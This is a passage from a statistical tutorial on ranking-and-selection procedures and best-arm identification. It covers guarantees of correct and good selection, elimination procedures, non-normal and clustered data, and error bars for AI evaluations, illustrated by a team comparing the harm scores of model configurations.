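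Sampling takes much longer when two means are close. For small α, separating two systems takes about Cσᵢⱼ² rounds divided by the square of the gap, where σᵢⱼ² is the variance of a paired difference. For the team, this gives about 240 rounds at a gap of 5 points, 5,900 at 1 point and 590,000 at 0.1. The true numbers are higher, because the formula leaves out the logarithm in the limits. In a test by Fan and colleagues on two systems, reducing the lead to a quarter of its original size raised the average total from about 4,000 observations to 81,000. If A and B were exactly tied for the highest mean, the comparison between them would never end in roughly 97 cases out of 100. A tie between inferior systems is less serious, since the best system will normally eliminate both.

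However, KN++ takes more observations when users set the margin too small. In the next table, the systems' means are equally spaced, and the entries are average total observations.

| Systems | Margin-free | KN++, δ = true lead | KN++, δ = half the lead | KN++, δ = an eighth of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,816 | 1,371 | 3,247 | 14,700 |
| 100 | 4,388 | 2,710 | 5,506 | 25,140 |
| 500 | 9,138 | 7,217 | 10,770 | 36,280 |

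A user who knew the true lead would do better with KN++. The advantage shrinks as k grows, because a margin suited to the top two systems is too small for most of the other pairs. For a single pair, Fan and colleagues calculated that KN++ needs about a fifth as many observations as the margin-free procedure when the margin equals the true gap, and that the margin-free procedure needs fewer once the gap exceeds five times the margin.

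They also applied the procedures to 495 plans for stationing four ambulances in a simulated city. They compared the plans by the proportion of calls that an ambulance reached within eight minutes, which was 81.89% for the best plan and 81.62% for the second best. With a margin of one percentage point, KN++ took 7,943 observations on average and selected the best plan 93% of the time. With a margin of 0.1 points, it always selected the best plan but took about 110,700 observations. The margin-free procedure also always selected the best plan and took about 21,000 observations.

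To rule out an endless run, the user can set an error tolerance, which is a difference too small to matter. The procedure then stops when the limits imply that any remaining gap is smaller than the tolerance. Although it resembles a margin, the tolerance has little effect on the sample size when the means are well separated. With 50 evenly spaced systems, cutting the tolerance from the full lead to a fifth of it raised the average total from 3,119 observations to 3,615. The same change in the margin raised KN++'s total from 2,002 to 12,540. In the slippage configuration, however, the margin-free procedure took 47,810 observations with the tolerance equal to the lead, while KN++ took 15,760.

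Later designs try to combine the two approaches. Wang, Wan and Chen (2023), in *Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection*, built on Wald's sequential test and made the margin optional. Zhou, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems*, studied the related problem of deciding which systems have means below a fixed threshold. Their equivalent of the margin is a tolerance that the user sets around the threshold.

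Suppose the team wants to know which configurations have a mean harm score below 35, with a tolerance of 5 points. A wrong decision counts as an error only if the configuration's mean is at most 30 or at least 40. Alongside the ordinary test, the procedure runs two quicker tests with a tolerance of 10 points, one with its threshold at 30 and the other at 40, and accepts their result only if they agree. The test at 30 is designed to detect any configuration at 40 or above, so both can call such a configuration safe only if this test makes an error. The test at 40 protects configurations at 30 or below in the same way. The wider tolerance therefore speeds up the clear cases and keeps the original guarantee, which Zhou and colleagues prove for normal data.

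Adapting a tolerance to the data can be unsafe. According to Zhou and colleagues, an adaptive procedure from 2018 could stop without reaching the promised confidence when a mean was very close to the threshold. Their procedure needs about as many observations as the ordinary test in such cases, and far fewer when the means are well away from the threshold.

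## What is guaranteed when the leading systems are close

The indifference-zone guarantee does not apply when the best system's true mean leads by less than δ. With true means of 45, 42, 30, 30 and 22 and a margin of 5 points, a procedure could satisfy the guarantee and still usually select E, the least harmful configuration, or even never stop sampling. The team cannot check whether the guarantee applies because it does not know the true means.

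Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, doubt that the best system often leads the others by at least the margin. The more systems there are, the more likely it is that several are close to the best. This is also likely when a search program has proposed the candidates, since a good search tends to find designs of similar quality.

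They also object that the guarantee can lead users to set the margin too small. A user is supposed to set δ at the smallest difference worth detecting, but the guarantee holds only if the true lead is at least δ. A team that would accept any configuration within 5 points of the most harmful might therefore set the margin at 2.5, hoping that the true lead is at least that large. Bechhofer's procedure then needs 598 runs of each configuration instead of 150, and the team still does not know whether the guarantee applies.

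### Good selection

Call a system good if its true mean is less than δ below that of the best system, and bad otherwise. The best system itself is always good. The probability of good selection, or PGS, is the probability that the procedure selects a good system. Eckman and Henderson want procedures to satisfy

PGS ≥ 1−α for every set of true means.

This guarantee applies however small the best system's lead is, and the margin is a tolerance for how far the selected system may fall short of the best. If the true means are 45, 42, 30, 30 and 22, the first two systems, A and B, both count as good, and the team must end up with one of them at least 95% of the time.

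Any procedure with this guarantee also has the indifference-zone guarantee. When the best system leads by at least δ, every other system is bad, so the only good selection is the correct one and the PGS equals the PCS. This requires counting a system exactly δ behind the best as bad, because in the slippage configuration every rival is exactly δ behind. Some papers count such a system as good, including Zhong and Hong (2018), *Fully Sequential Ranking and Selection Procedures with PAC Guarantee*, but this makes little difference in practice.

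### A procedure with only the weaker guarantee

It would be natural to expect the converse to hold as well. If a procedure can find A when every rival is 5 points behind, a second good configuration should only make a good selection easier. With two systems the converse does hold, because both are good whenever the lead is below δ. With three or more it can fail, and Eckman and Henderson prove this with a deliberately perverse procedure for a known common variance:

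1. Choose a number r that is large enough (above 1.28 for five systems). Take n = ⌈2(h + r)²σ²/δ²⌉ observations from each system, where h is Bechhofer's constant.
2. If the highest sample mean leads the second highest by more than rσ√(2/n), select the system with the highest.
3. Otherwise, ignore the top two systems and select one of the others at random.

With r = 2, the team runs each configuration 554 times, and the lead required in step 2 is 2.4 points. The extra runs protect the indifference-zone guarantee, so if A is truly at least 5 points ahead, its sample mean leads all the others by more than 2.4 points at least 95% of the time.

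Suppose that A and B both have a true mean of 45, and that C, D and E have true means of 30, 30 and 22. A and B will almost certainly have the two highest sample means, and these will be within 2.4 points of each other about 95% of the time. When they are, the procedure selects C, D or E. If B's true mean is 42 instead, the procedure still makes a bad selection about 31% of the time. With a larger r and bad systems that are further behind, Eckman and Henderson can bring the probability of a bad selection as close to 1 as they like.

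Nobody would use this procedure, but it shows that the indifference-zone guarantee does not imply good selection, so each procedure needs a separate argument for it. Hong and colleagues explain this in terms of hypothesis tests. The indifference-zone guarantee requires a procedure to control its errors only where some system leads by at least δ, while good selection requires control over a larger set of means.

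### Why the simpler procedures guarantee good selection

For many procedures, a short proof turns the indifference-zone guarantee into a guarantee of good selection. It compares the true set of means with a similar set that lies in the preference zone. To construct the second set, lower every good system except the best until it is exactly δ below the best, and leave the others alone. For the team, 45, 42, 30, 30 and 22 becomes 45, 40, 30, 30 and 22. The proof then has four steps:

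1. The PGS with B at 42 is at least the probability that A's sample mean exceeds those of C, D and E. When this happens, the procedure selects either A or B, whatever B's sample mean is.
2. This probability stays the same when B's true mean drops to 40, because B plays no part in the comparison.
3. With B at 40, the probability that A's sample mean exceeds those of C, D and E is at least the probability that it exceeds all four others, since beating four rivals is harder than beating three of them.
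4. That last probability is the PCS with B at 40. These means are in the preference zone, so it is at least 95%.

Raising A to 47 would also have produced a lead of 5 points, but it would have widened A's leads over C, D and E. That would have changed the probability in step 2 in the wrong direction for the proof.

Step 2 assumes that changing one system's true mean does not affect the joint distribution of the other systems' sample means. Volker Guiard published this condition in 1996, after Fabian found a more restrictive one in 1962. Bechhofer's procedure satisfies Guiard's condition because the systems are independent and all the sample sizes are fixed. Rinott's procedure and Dudewicz and Dalal's also satisfy it, because each system's sample size depends only on its own variance estimate. All three procedures therefore guarantee good selection.

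The systems do not have to be independent. Eckman and Henderson's *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (2018) lists two procedures, one of them Nelson and Matejcik's version of Rinott's, that can meet the condition even though they share random inputs between systems. The data also do not have to be normal. The same argument covers Sobel and Marilyn Huyett's 1957 procedure for finding the highest success rate from yes-or-no results, once the proof allows for ties.

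With Bechhofer's procedure, 150 runs of each configuration and true means of 45, 42, 30, 30 and 22, the team selects A about 90% of the time and B nearly all the rest, so the PCS is below the 95% target but the PGS is almost 100%. A harder case has means of 45, 42, 40, 40 and 40. If B were also at 40, as in the slippage configuration, the total error of 4.9% would be split equally among the four rivals, and C, D and E would together account for 3.7%. Raising B to 42 can only reduce their share, so the PGS is at least 96.3%.

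### How elimination breaks the argument

In KN, B's true mean affects when B eliminates A or C, and so how many runs they get and whether they remain at the end. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails.

Zhong and Hong describe how this could lead to a bad selection. Suppose the true means are 45, 42, 39, 30 and 22. C counts as bad because it is 6 points behind A. KN limits the chance that C eliminates A to 1.25%, but its proof sets no such limit on the chance that B eliminates A, because B is only 3 points behind. If B does eliminate A, then A can no longer eliminate C. B leads C by only 3 points, so C may well eliminate B, leaving the team with a configuration 6 points below the best.

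In this example the sequence is improbable. A would typically eliminate C around round 85, when the allowance is still about 6 points, so B would have to lead A by at least that much even though its true mean is 3 points lower. But a proof has to bound the risk for every set of means, including sets with hundreds of systems near the top.

Kim and Nelson published a proof of good selection for KN, as did Pichitlamken and colleagues for their related procedure. Eckman and Henderson call both proofs incorrect, but they do not dispute the separate proof of correct selection in the preference zone. In their tutorial, they list good selection for KN and for Paulson's original procedure as an open question. Nobody seems to have published either a proof for KN or a counterexample since the journal version of their longer paper, *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Ranking-and-Selection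 Procedures*, came out in 2021. BIZ has no proof of good selection either. Newer elimination procedures, such as those of Wang and colleagues, are still designed for correct selection.

One possible proof requires that raising one system's true mean never makes the procedure more likely to select any other system, a condition Anthony Hayter stated in 1994. Under this condition, lowering the means of the other good systems one at a time to δ below the best never makes the procedure less likely to select a bad system, so the PGS cannot rise. The final means are in the preference zone, where the PGS is at least 1−α, so it must also be at least 1−α for the original means.

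Hayter also showed that elimination can violate this condition, even though nobody would expect a competitor to benefit from a stronger field. For example, a team might compare three configurations, with A at 45, B at 40 and C lower still. The team runs each one 20 times and drops the one with the lowest average. It then runs the remaining two long enough that the more harmful one is practically certain to win. A can lose only if it is dropped after the first 20 runs, which requires both B and C to have higher averages.

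If C's true mean is 10, this practically never happens, so the team hardly ever selects B. If C's true mean is 39, A has the lowest average about 8% of the time, and the team then selects B. Raising C has increased B's chance from almost nothing to about 8%. Eckman and Henderson suspect that NSGS could behave similarly if the user allowed a large error in screening and a very small one in selection, which would make the second stage very long.

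A procedure that violates Hayter's condition can still select well, but one way of proving that it does is lost. Eckman and Henderson show that a weaker condition is enough: raising a system's mean must not make the procedure more likely to select a system worse than that one. This permits what happens in Hayter's example, because B is better than C. However, checking this condition for a procedure like KN requires working out how one system's mean affects a series of eliminations, and they see no easy way to do that.

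### What the repairs cost

An elimination procedure can guarantee good selection if it controls two kinds of error, which the proof in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) treats separately. The first is that the best system fails to eliminate a bad system, and the second is that a good system eliminates the best. KN controls only the first.

Zhong and Hong control both in a modified version of Paulson's procedure. They add δ to the allowance in round r, changing it from a/r − λ to a/r − λ + δ. The procedure stops at the round in which Paulson's original allowance reaches zero and selects the surviving system with the highest sample mean.

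With the wider allowance, a rival tied with A has to get 5 points further ahead to eliminate it. Its chance of doing so is therefore no greater than that of a rival 5 points behind under Paulson's original rule, which is at most 1.25% in the team's case. This limits the risk from each good rival. For a bad rival, Paulson's calculation shows that the chance of it ever leading A by more than a/r − λ is at most 1.25%. That threshold falls to zero by the last round, so the chance that the bad rival is ahead of A at the end is also at most 1.25%. With four rivals, these risks add up to at most 5%.

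The extra sampling depends on how far behind the inferior systems are. For a system g points below the best, with g > δ, Zhong and Hong show that the expected sample size grows by a factor of (g + λ)/(g + λ − δ) in the limit as α approaches zero. The table applies this to the team's problem with λ = 1.25.

| True gap to the leader (points) | Typical round of elimination, Paulson | Typical round, wider allowance | Ratio |
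|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 22 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 29 | 42 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 42 | 75 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 75 | 374 | 5 |

Clearly inferior configurations need only slightly more runs than before, but one at the edge of the tolerance needs five times as many. Zhong and Hong consider the extra runs acceptable when there are many systems, because most will be far behind. Their version for unknown variances allows shared inputs but must end all comparisons at the same round, which the noisiest pair determines. If some comparisons ended earlier, a good system could again eliminate the best.

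Kao and Lai had already widened Paulson's limits in 1980, as had Jennison and colleagues in 1982, though Eckman and Henderson find the results excessively conservative. Edwards (1987), in *Extended-Paulson Sequential Selection*, constructed a procedure for equal, known variances with a stronger confidence statement than the indifference-zone guarantee. As the sample sizes grow, it needs no more observations than the traditional procedures.

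Another solution is to separate elimination from the final selection. *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015) does this with GSP, a procedure for large problems run on many processors. Its screening does not assume that the best system leads by δ, so the best system is likely to survive even when it has close rivals. A final stage based on Rinott's procedure then chooses among the survivors and guarantees good selection as long as the best system is among them.

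In 1968 Bechhofer, Jack Kiefer and Sobel published a sequential procedure that eliminates no systems and takes one observation from each in every round. It stops when the probability that the leader is best, calculated as if the means were in the slippage configuration, exceeds 1−α. Later proofs showed that it guarantees good selection, but it keeps sampling clearly inferior systems until the end.

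### A bound on the best mean

Bechhofer's proof contains a stronger result than the one he used it for. Its last line concerns the event that, for every rival i of the best system k,

(X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ) − (μᵢ − μₖ) < δ.

This event occurs when sampling error raises no rival's sample mean by δ or more relative to the best system's. The true means have been subtracted out, so the probability of the event does not depend on them. Since that probability is at least 1−α in the slippage configuration, it is at least 1−α for every set of true means.

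Let s be the system that the procedure selects. If s is not the best system, the inequality applies to it, and rearranging gives

μₖ − μₛ < δ − (X̄ₛ − X̄ₖ).

The procedure selected s because it had the highest sample mean, so X̄ₛ − X̄ₖ cannot be negative and the right-hand side is at most δ. If s is the best system, there is no shortfall at all. With probability at least 1−α, then,

μₖ < μₛ + δ.

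This is another proof of good selection, but the inequality also limits how far the true means of the unselected systems can exceed that of the selected one. After 150 runs of each configuration, a team that has selected A can report with 95% confidence, whatever the lead, that no configuration has a true mean harm 5 or more points above A's. However, this bound is relative to A's true mean, which the team has only estimated. If the team could also establish that A's true mean is at most 40, it would have a ceiling of 45 for all five configurations.

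Statisticians call this kind of inference multiple comparisons with the best. Eckman and Henderson credit Matejcik and Nelson with showing in 1995 that the procedures of Rinott and of Dudewicz and Dalal allow it at the same confidence as the selection. The bound is hard to establish for procedures that keep checking the data, and proving it for KN would settle the open question about good selection.

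Fabian had found a sharper version in 1962. If s is not the best system, the best system's sample mean is no higher than the second-highest one, so X̄ₛ − X̄ₖ is at least as large as the observed lead, L. The shortfall is therefore less than δ − L. Allowing for the case where s is the best, the team can replace δ with

D = max{0, δ − L}

and state with the same confidence that the selected system's true mean is at most D below the best. Suppose that the sample means after 150 runs are 44.1 for A and 40.3 for B, with the others lower. The observed lead is 3.8 points, so with 95% confidence no configuration's true mean is more than 1.2 points above A's. The sharper statement requires no further runs.

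If the observed lead is 5 points or more, D is zero, and the team can state that A is the most harmful configuration without any condition on the true means. Gupta's subset rule, with its allowance of just under 5 points, would also keep only A. The 95% still applies to all uses of the procedure together, and the proportion of true statements may be lower among uses with a large observed lead.

### Probably approximately correct selection

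Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name best-arm identification, after the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. They normally aim for a guarantee of good selection, which they call probably approximately correct (PAC) selection, and rarely use the indifference zone. "Probably" refers to the confidence level 1−α and "approximately" to the tolerance δ.

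Bandit researchers usually assume that observations lie in a known range or have a known bound on their variance, instead of assuming normality with an unknown variance. Eyal Even-Dar, Shie Mannor and Yishay Mansour use this in a simple method they call the Naive algorithm. With observations between 0 and 1, it takes

n = (2/δ²) ln(2k/α)

observations from each arm and selects the one with the highest sample mean.

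A bad arm's true mean is at least δ below the best arm's, so it can beat the best arm only if its own sample mean is at least δ/2 too high or the best arm's is at least δ/2 too low. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any independent observations in a known range, limits the probability of each of these errors to exp(−nδ²/2), which is α/(2k) for the chosen n. Each bad arm therefore beats the best with probability at most α/k. There are at most k−1 bad arms, so the probability that any of them beats the best is below α.

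The team's scores run from 0 to 100, so a margin of 5 points becomes 0.05 on the bandit scale. The formula then requires 4,239 runs of each configuration, about 28 times as many as Bechhofer's procedure. Part of the difference arises because the formula allows for a standard deviation of up to 50, the largest possible on this range, while Bechhofer's procedure uses a known standard deviation of 20. But to use the formula, the team doesn't need to know the variance or the shape of the distribution.

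The same inequalities can also be used to prove good selection for some procedures that eliminate arms, such as the Successive Elimination and Median Elimination algorithms of Even-Dar and colleagues. These inequalities are not available when the data are normal and the variance has no known bound, which is one reason the proofs do not carry over directly to KN.

### Returning a group when the lead is unclear

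A procedure with guaranteed good selection returns a single system even when two are nearly tied, and doesn't indicate that the other is close. In 1987 Pinyuen Chen and Sobel proposed an integrated design, for systems with a known common variance, that selects one system when the lead is clear and returns a group when it is not. Chen adapted the design to finding the most likely of several categories in *An Integrated Formulation for Selecting the Most Probable Multinomial Cell*.

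Chen and Zhang (2002), in *An Integrated Selection Formulation for the Best Normal Mean*, extended it to unknown and unequal variances. Their procedure must meet two requirements. If the best system leads by at least δ, it must select that system alone with probability at least P₁. If the lead is smaller, whatever it returns must include the best system with probability at least P₂. The procedure samples in two stages and uses weighted means, as Dudewicz and Dalal's does, and then applies this rule:

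- If the highest weighted mean leads the second highest by at least c, select that system. The threshold c must be smaller than δ.
- Otherwise, return every system whose weighted mean is no more than d below the second highest.

The hardest case is the slippage configuration for the first requirement and a tie among all the systems for the second. Every set of means falls under one of the two requirements, so the result contains the best system with probability at least the smaller of P₁ and P₂, even though the user never learns which requirement applied.

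Chen and Zhang give an example with three simulated populations whose true means are 4, 4.5 and 5.5. They set δ at 1, c at 0.5 and both probabilities at 95%, and begin with 15 observations from each population. The sample variances lead to final sample sizes of 21, 24 and 59. The weighted means are 3.95, 4.38 and 5.45, so the third population leads by 1.07 and the procedure selects it alone. If the lead had been below 0.5, the procedure would have returned every population within 0.31 of the second-highest mean.

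Allowing the procedure to return a group increases the number of observations it needs. A clear winner now has to lead by c in the sample, so the formula for the sample size uses δ − c in place of δ. If c is half of δ, each system needs four times as many observations for the same constant. In the example, Dudewicz and Dalal's procedure would have taken its minimum of 16 observations from each population, 48 in all instead of 104. For the team, with a first stage of 20 runs, a configuration with a sample standard deviation of 20 would need about 680 runs instead of 170.

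### How bad the failures can be

A guarantee of good selection does not limit the shortfall in the other 5% of cases. In those cases, the team could select a configuration 6 points below the best or one that is entirely harmless. On a scale from 0 to 100, a PGS of 95% with a margin of 5 points allows an average shortfall of almost 10 points.

Under Bechhofer's procedure, large failures are much rarer than small ones, because a configuration can win only if its sample mean exceeds that of the best. With 150 runs, a configuration 5 points behind the best has the higher sample mean about 1.5% of the time, and one 10 points behind does less than once in 100,000. Eckman and Henderson caution against assuming the same of every procedure. They leave the question open, but their own counterexample refutes a similar assumption, that a procedure with the indifference-zone guarantee will also select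 well when the lead is small.

A user who cares about the size of the shortfall can control its average, the expected opportunity cost, directly. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, point to two procedures from 2005, by Chick and Yaozhong Wu, that sample in two stages and keep this average below a limit the user sets. Such a limit also implies a bound on the PGS. A bad selection costs at least δ, so bad selections cannot be frequent if the average is low:

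PGS ≥ 1 − (expected opportunity cost)/δ.

To obtain a PGS of 95% in this way with a margin of 5 points, the team would have to keep the average shortfall at or below 0.25 points. The bound is usually loose, and is exact only when every failure falls exactly 5 points short and every good selection is the best system, as in the slippage configuration. Another weakness is that an average of 0.25 points could mean a 5-point shortfall in one use out of 20 or a 50-point shortfall in one out of 200.

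## When the data are not normal or not independent

Nearly all the guarantees described so far assume that the observations are normally distributed and independent. Kim and Nelson warn that simulation output rarely meets these conditions. For example, waiting times in a shop cannot be negative, and a long wait for one customer usually means a long wait for the next. The safety team has similar problems if its grader records only whether a run was harmful, or if the team runs the same tasks repeatedly.

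### What each assumption does

The proofs use several assumptions, and each can fail separately.

| Assumption | Procedures that need it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and sums behave like normal variables | All those designed for normal data | The error rate differs from α, especially with small samples or very skewed data |
| The sample mean is independent of the variance estimate | Rinott, Dudewicz–Dalal, NSGS, KN | Sampling stops too early when the first results are misleading |
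| Repeated observations of a system are independent | All | Averages are less precise than the formula assumes, so the sample is too small |
| Different systems are independent | Bechhofer, Rinott, NSGS, BIZ | Negative correlation between systems can push the PCS below its target |
| Variances are known | Bechhofer, BIZ | A variance that is set too low makes the sample too small |

Non-normal data often do little harm, because the central limit theorem makes the average of many independent observations approximately normal. The number of observations needed depends on the shape of the distribution. Dong and Zhu (2017), in *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions*, tested the normal sample-size formula on two exponential systems with means of 1 and 0.91. Exponential data are strongly skewed, but with 598 observations of each system the error rate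 was 4.97%, against a permitted 5%. The comparison uses only the difference between the systems, and taking that difference largely cancels the skewness when the two distributions are similar.

Their second example was deliberately extreme. On the team's scale, one system always scores 0.8. The other scores 100 once in a thousand runs and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.1. For a permitted error of 1%, the normal formula requires 111 observations. But a single score of 100 among them raises the second system's average to 0.9, above the first system's 0.8. As a result, the procedure selected the wrong system 10.6% of the time.

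Estimating the variance adds another difficulty, because Stein's theorem requires the sample mean to be independent of the sample variance, which is true only of normal data. If a distribution has a long upper tail, a sample that misses the tail has both a low mean and a low variance. A two-stage procedure then takes few further observations of the system whose mean it has underestimated.

### Averaging into batches

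A common remedy is to average a group of raw outputs and treat the average as one observation. Sometimes the outputs fall into natural groups, as in Kim and Nelson's example of a shop that opens at 6 a.m. and closes when the last customer to arrive before 9 p.m. has left. The average wait over one simulated day is roughly normal because it combines many customers, and separately simulated days are independent.

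A factory that runs around the clock has no natural stopping point, so an analyst may simulate it in one long run and cut the output into batches. The batch averages are closer to normal than the raw outputs. They are also less dependent, because most outputs in one batch are far in time from most outputs in the next. Kim and Nelson report that batches of several thousand outputs are common.

Batching independent outputs does not by itself require more data for the same precision. The average of b outputs has variance σ²/b, so KN's triangles span only 1/b as many batches as they would individual outputs. But batching delays elimination, because the procedure can compare systems only when a batch is complete, and its first stage must consist of whole batches.

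With batches of ten runs and a first stage of 20 batches, the team would run every configuration 200 times, 1,000 runs in all, before it could drop even E. In the invented KN run, the whole selection took 297 runs. A first stage of ten batches would halve the initial number of runs but require a larger constant. Kim and Nelson therefore prefer procedures that use the raw outputs directly, which require a different kind of proof.

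### Asymptotic validity

Kim and Nelson consider it largely hopeless to prove a finite-sample guarantee unless the data are normal and independent. They aim instead for asymptotic validity, meaning that the guarantee holds in the limit as the sample size grows.

Letting the margin δ approach zero while the true differences stay fixed cannot distinguish a valid procedure from an invalid one. Suppose A leads every other configuration by 5 points. At δ = 2.5, Bechhofer's procedure takes 598 runs of each configuration and selects A more than 99.99% of the time, and the PCS approaches 1 as δ approaches zero. But the PCS would also approach 1 if the constant h were half its correct value, because any average of enough independent observations is close to its true mean.

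In *On the Asymptotic Validity of Fully Sequential Selection Procedures for Steady-State Simulation* (2006), Kim and Nelson therefore let the true differences shrink with δ. If A's lead always equals δ, halving both quadruples the sample size and halves the standard error of the difference between two averages. The lead stays at about 2.16 standard errors, so the selection never becomes easier, while the averages become closer to normal. The PCS then approaches 95% if h is correct and a lower value if h is too small. Kim and Nelson interpret the limit as describing increasingly difficult problems, which are the ones that matter because errors are rare in easy problems.

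In Dong and Zhu's extreme example, the error rate approaches the promised 1% as the lead and the margin shrink together. Halving both three times raises the required sample from 111 observations to 442, 1,766 and then 7,062, while the error rate falls from 10.6% to 7.3%, 3.4% and then 1.4%.

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier used the same limit for BIZ. They write the true means as δa₁, δa₂, …, δaₖ, where the numbers aᵢ stay fixed and the largest exceeds the others by at least 1. The proof then has three parts:

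1. Reducing δ stretches the experiment over a time proportional to 1/δ². On this scale, a version of the central limit theorem for whole paths shows that each system's running total approaches a Brownian motion, whatever the distribution of a single observation.
2. BIZ's selection depends on these paths. With probability 1, paths sufficiently close to the limiting ones lead to the same selection, so the PCS also converges.
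3. Frazier had already proved the guarantee for Brownian motion in continuous time, so the limiting PCS is at least 1−α.

They also show that the lowest of these limits in the preference zone is exactly 1−α, so avoiding the Bonferroni inequality still helps when the data are not normal. The observations must be independent.

None of this guarantees 95% at a margin of 5 points. The theorem does not specify how small δ must be, and in Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier's own tests, the procedure missed the target at some margins even with normal data. The theorem also takes the limit separately for each pattern of means. One pattern might reach 95% at a margin of 2 points and another only at 0.1, so the theorem does not establish a single margin that is small enough for all of them. A team relying on an asymptotic proof should simulate the procedure at its own margin, with data as skewed as it expects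 to see.

Procedures designed for particular distributions, such as Sobel and Huyett's for yes-or-no results, avoid some of this uncertainty. In *General-purpose ranking and selection for computer simulation*, Lee and Nelson (2016) took a step towards procedures that do not need to be tailored to one distribution.

### Pass-or-fail scores and rare harm

Many AI evaluations record only a pass or a fail, and the failures that matter most may be rare. Suppose the grader now records only whether a run caused serious harm, which happens in 3% of A's runs and 1% of B's. The team compares A and B with a margin of 2 percentage points, 95% confidence and a first stage of 20 runs each.

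In 44% of such experiments, neither configuration causes any serious harm in the first stage, so every variance estimate is zero. Rinott's formula then requires no further runs, and the team must choose at random between two averages of zero. KN continues, but its triangle now has size zero, so it eliminates the first configuration to cause harm in a round where the other does not. About a quarter of the time, that configuration is B, and KN wrongly eliminates it. These cases alone produce an error rate of about 11% for KN and 22% for Rinott's procedure, although both were meant to stay below 5%.

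If the team knew the true rates, the normal formula would require about 264 runs of each configuration. The Naive algorithm requires about 21,900, but it uses no variance estimate, so its sample size does not depend on whether harmful outcomes occur in a first stage. A much larger first stage would also help if it were large enough to produce several harmful outcomes.

Ordinary error bars fail for the same reason. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated pass-or-fail evaluations with known success rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. If a model passes or fails every question, this interval has zero width.

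They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely, with the variance calculated from that rate instead of from the sample. After 20 runs with no serious harm, both methods give an upper limit of about 16%, while the usual interval gives 0%, so the team would know that it had learned little about the rate of harm. However, an interval for one configuration does not guarantee a correct selection among five.

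### Running the same items many times

The team may have only 100 test items and run each one 50 times, which produces 5,000 scores per model. These are not 5,000 independent observations of the model's general behaviour, because all 50 runs of an item share whatever makes that item easy or hard.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. With n items drawn at random and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

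(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance of the items' own success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. A single run of a randomly drawn item has a variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. For 100 items and 50 runs, the variance of the average is

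(1/12 + 1/300)/100 ≈ 0.00087.

Dividing 1/4 by this number shows that the 5,000 scores carry about as much information as 288 independent ones. The table compares other designs under the same assumptions.

| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.1 | 2,143 |
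| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.9 | 288 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 | 300 |

However many times the team repeats the 100 items, it cannot get more information about new items than 300 independent runs would provide.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. Here m is 50 and ρ is 1/3, so the design effect is 1 + 49/3, or about 17.3, and 5,000/17.3 is again about 288.

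A selection procedure that ignores the groups can fall well short of its target PCS. Suppose half the variance in the team's original harm scores comes from the tasks, so that ρ = 0.5. If the team obtains Bechhofer's 150 runs by running 15 tasks ten times each, with different tasks for every configuration, the design effect is 5.5. The 150 runs then carry only as much information as about 27 independent runs, and the PCS in the slippage configuration falls from 95% to about 59%.

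Giving all the configurations the same tasks reduces this problem but does not remove it, because A may do more harm on some tasks and B on others. The simplest solution is to treat each task as one observation, averaging its runs as if they were a batch. In KN, each round would then use a new task, with the same number of runs for every surviving configuration. If a new task takes no more resources than another run of an old one, one run per task is most efficient.

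Groups can also arise when different items come from the same source. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions gave only as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a still larger effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns templates of school mathematics problems into many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small mathematics model's average score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The naive 95% interval was about equally wide in both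 cases, but in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The usual correction estimates the variation between groups from the evaluation itself. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this by resampling whole groups instead of single answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, which fits a model with a random effect for each group and assumes that the correlation between answers is the same within every group.

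All such corrections need enough groups, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard minimum of about 50. With Qiu's ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage only from 51% to 85%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction failed on small grouped datasets, where only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the right coverage.

Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for GSM-Symbolic sets built from few templates. The correction may be small on other benchmarks. For a typical system on SWE-bench Verified, which takes software tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository accounted for about 3% of the variance. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information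 as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

### The sampled unit determines the population

Whether 5,000 runs of 100 items are enough depends on whether the team cares only about those 100 items. If so, differences between items are not a source of error, and the standard error in Miller's example is about 0.6 points instead of 2.9.

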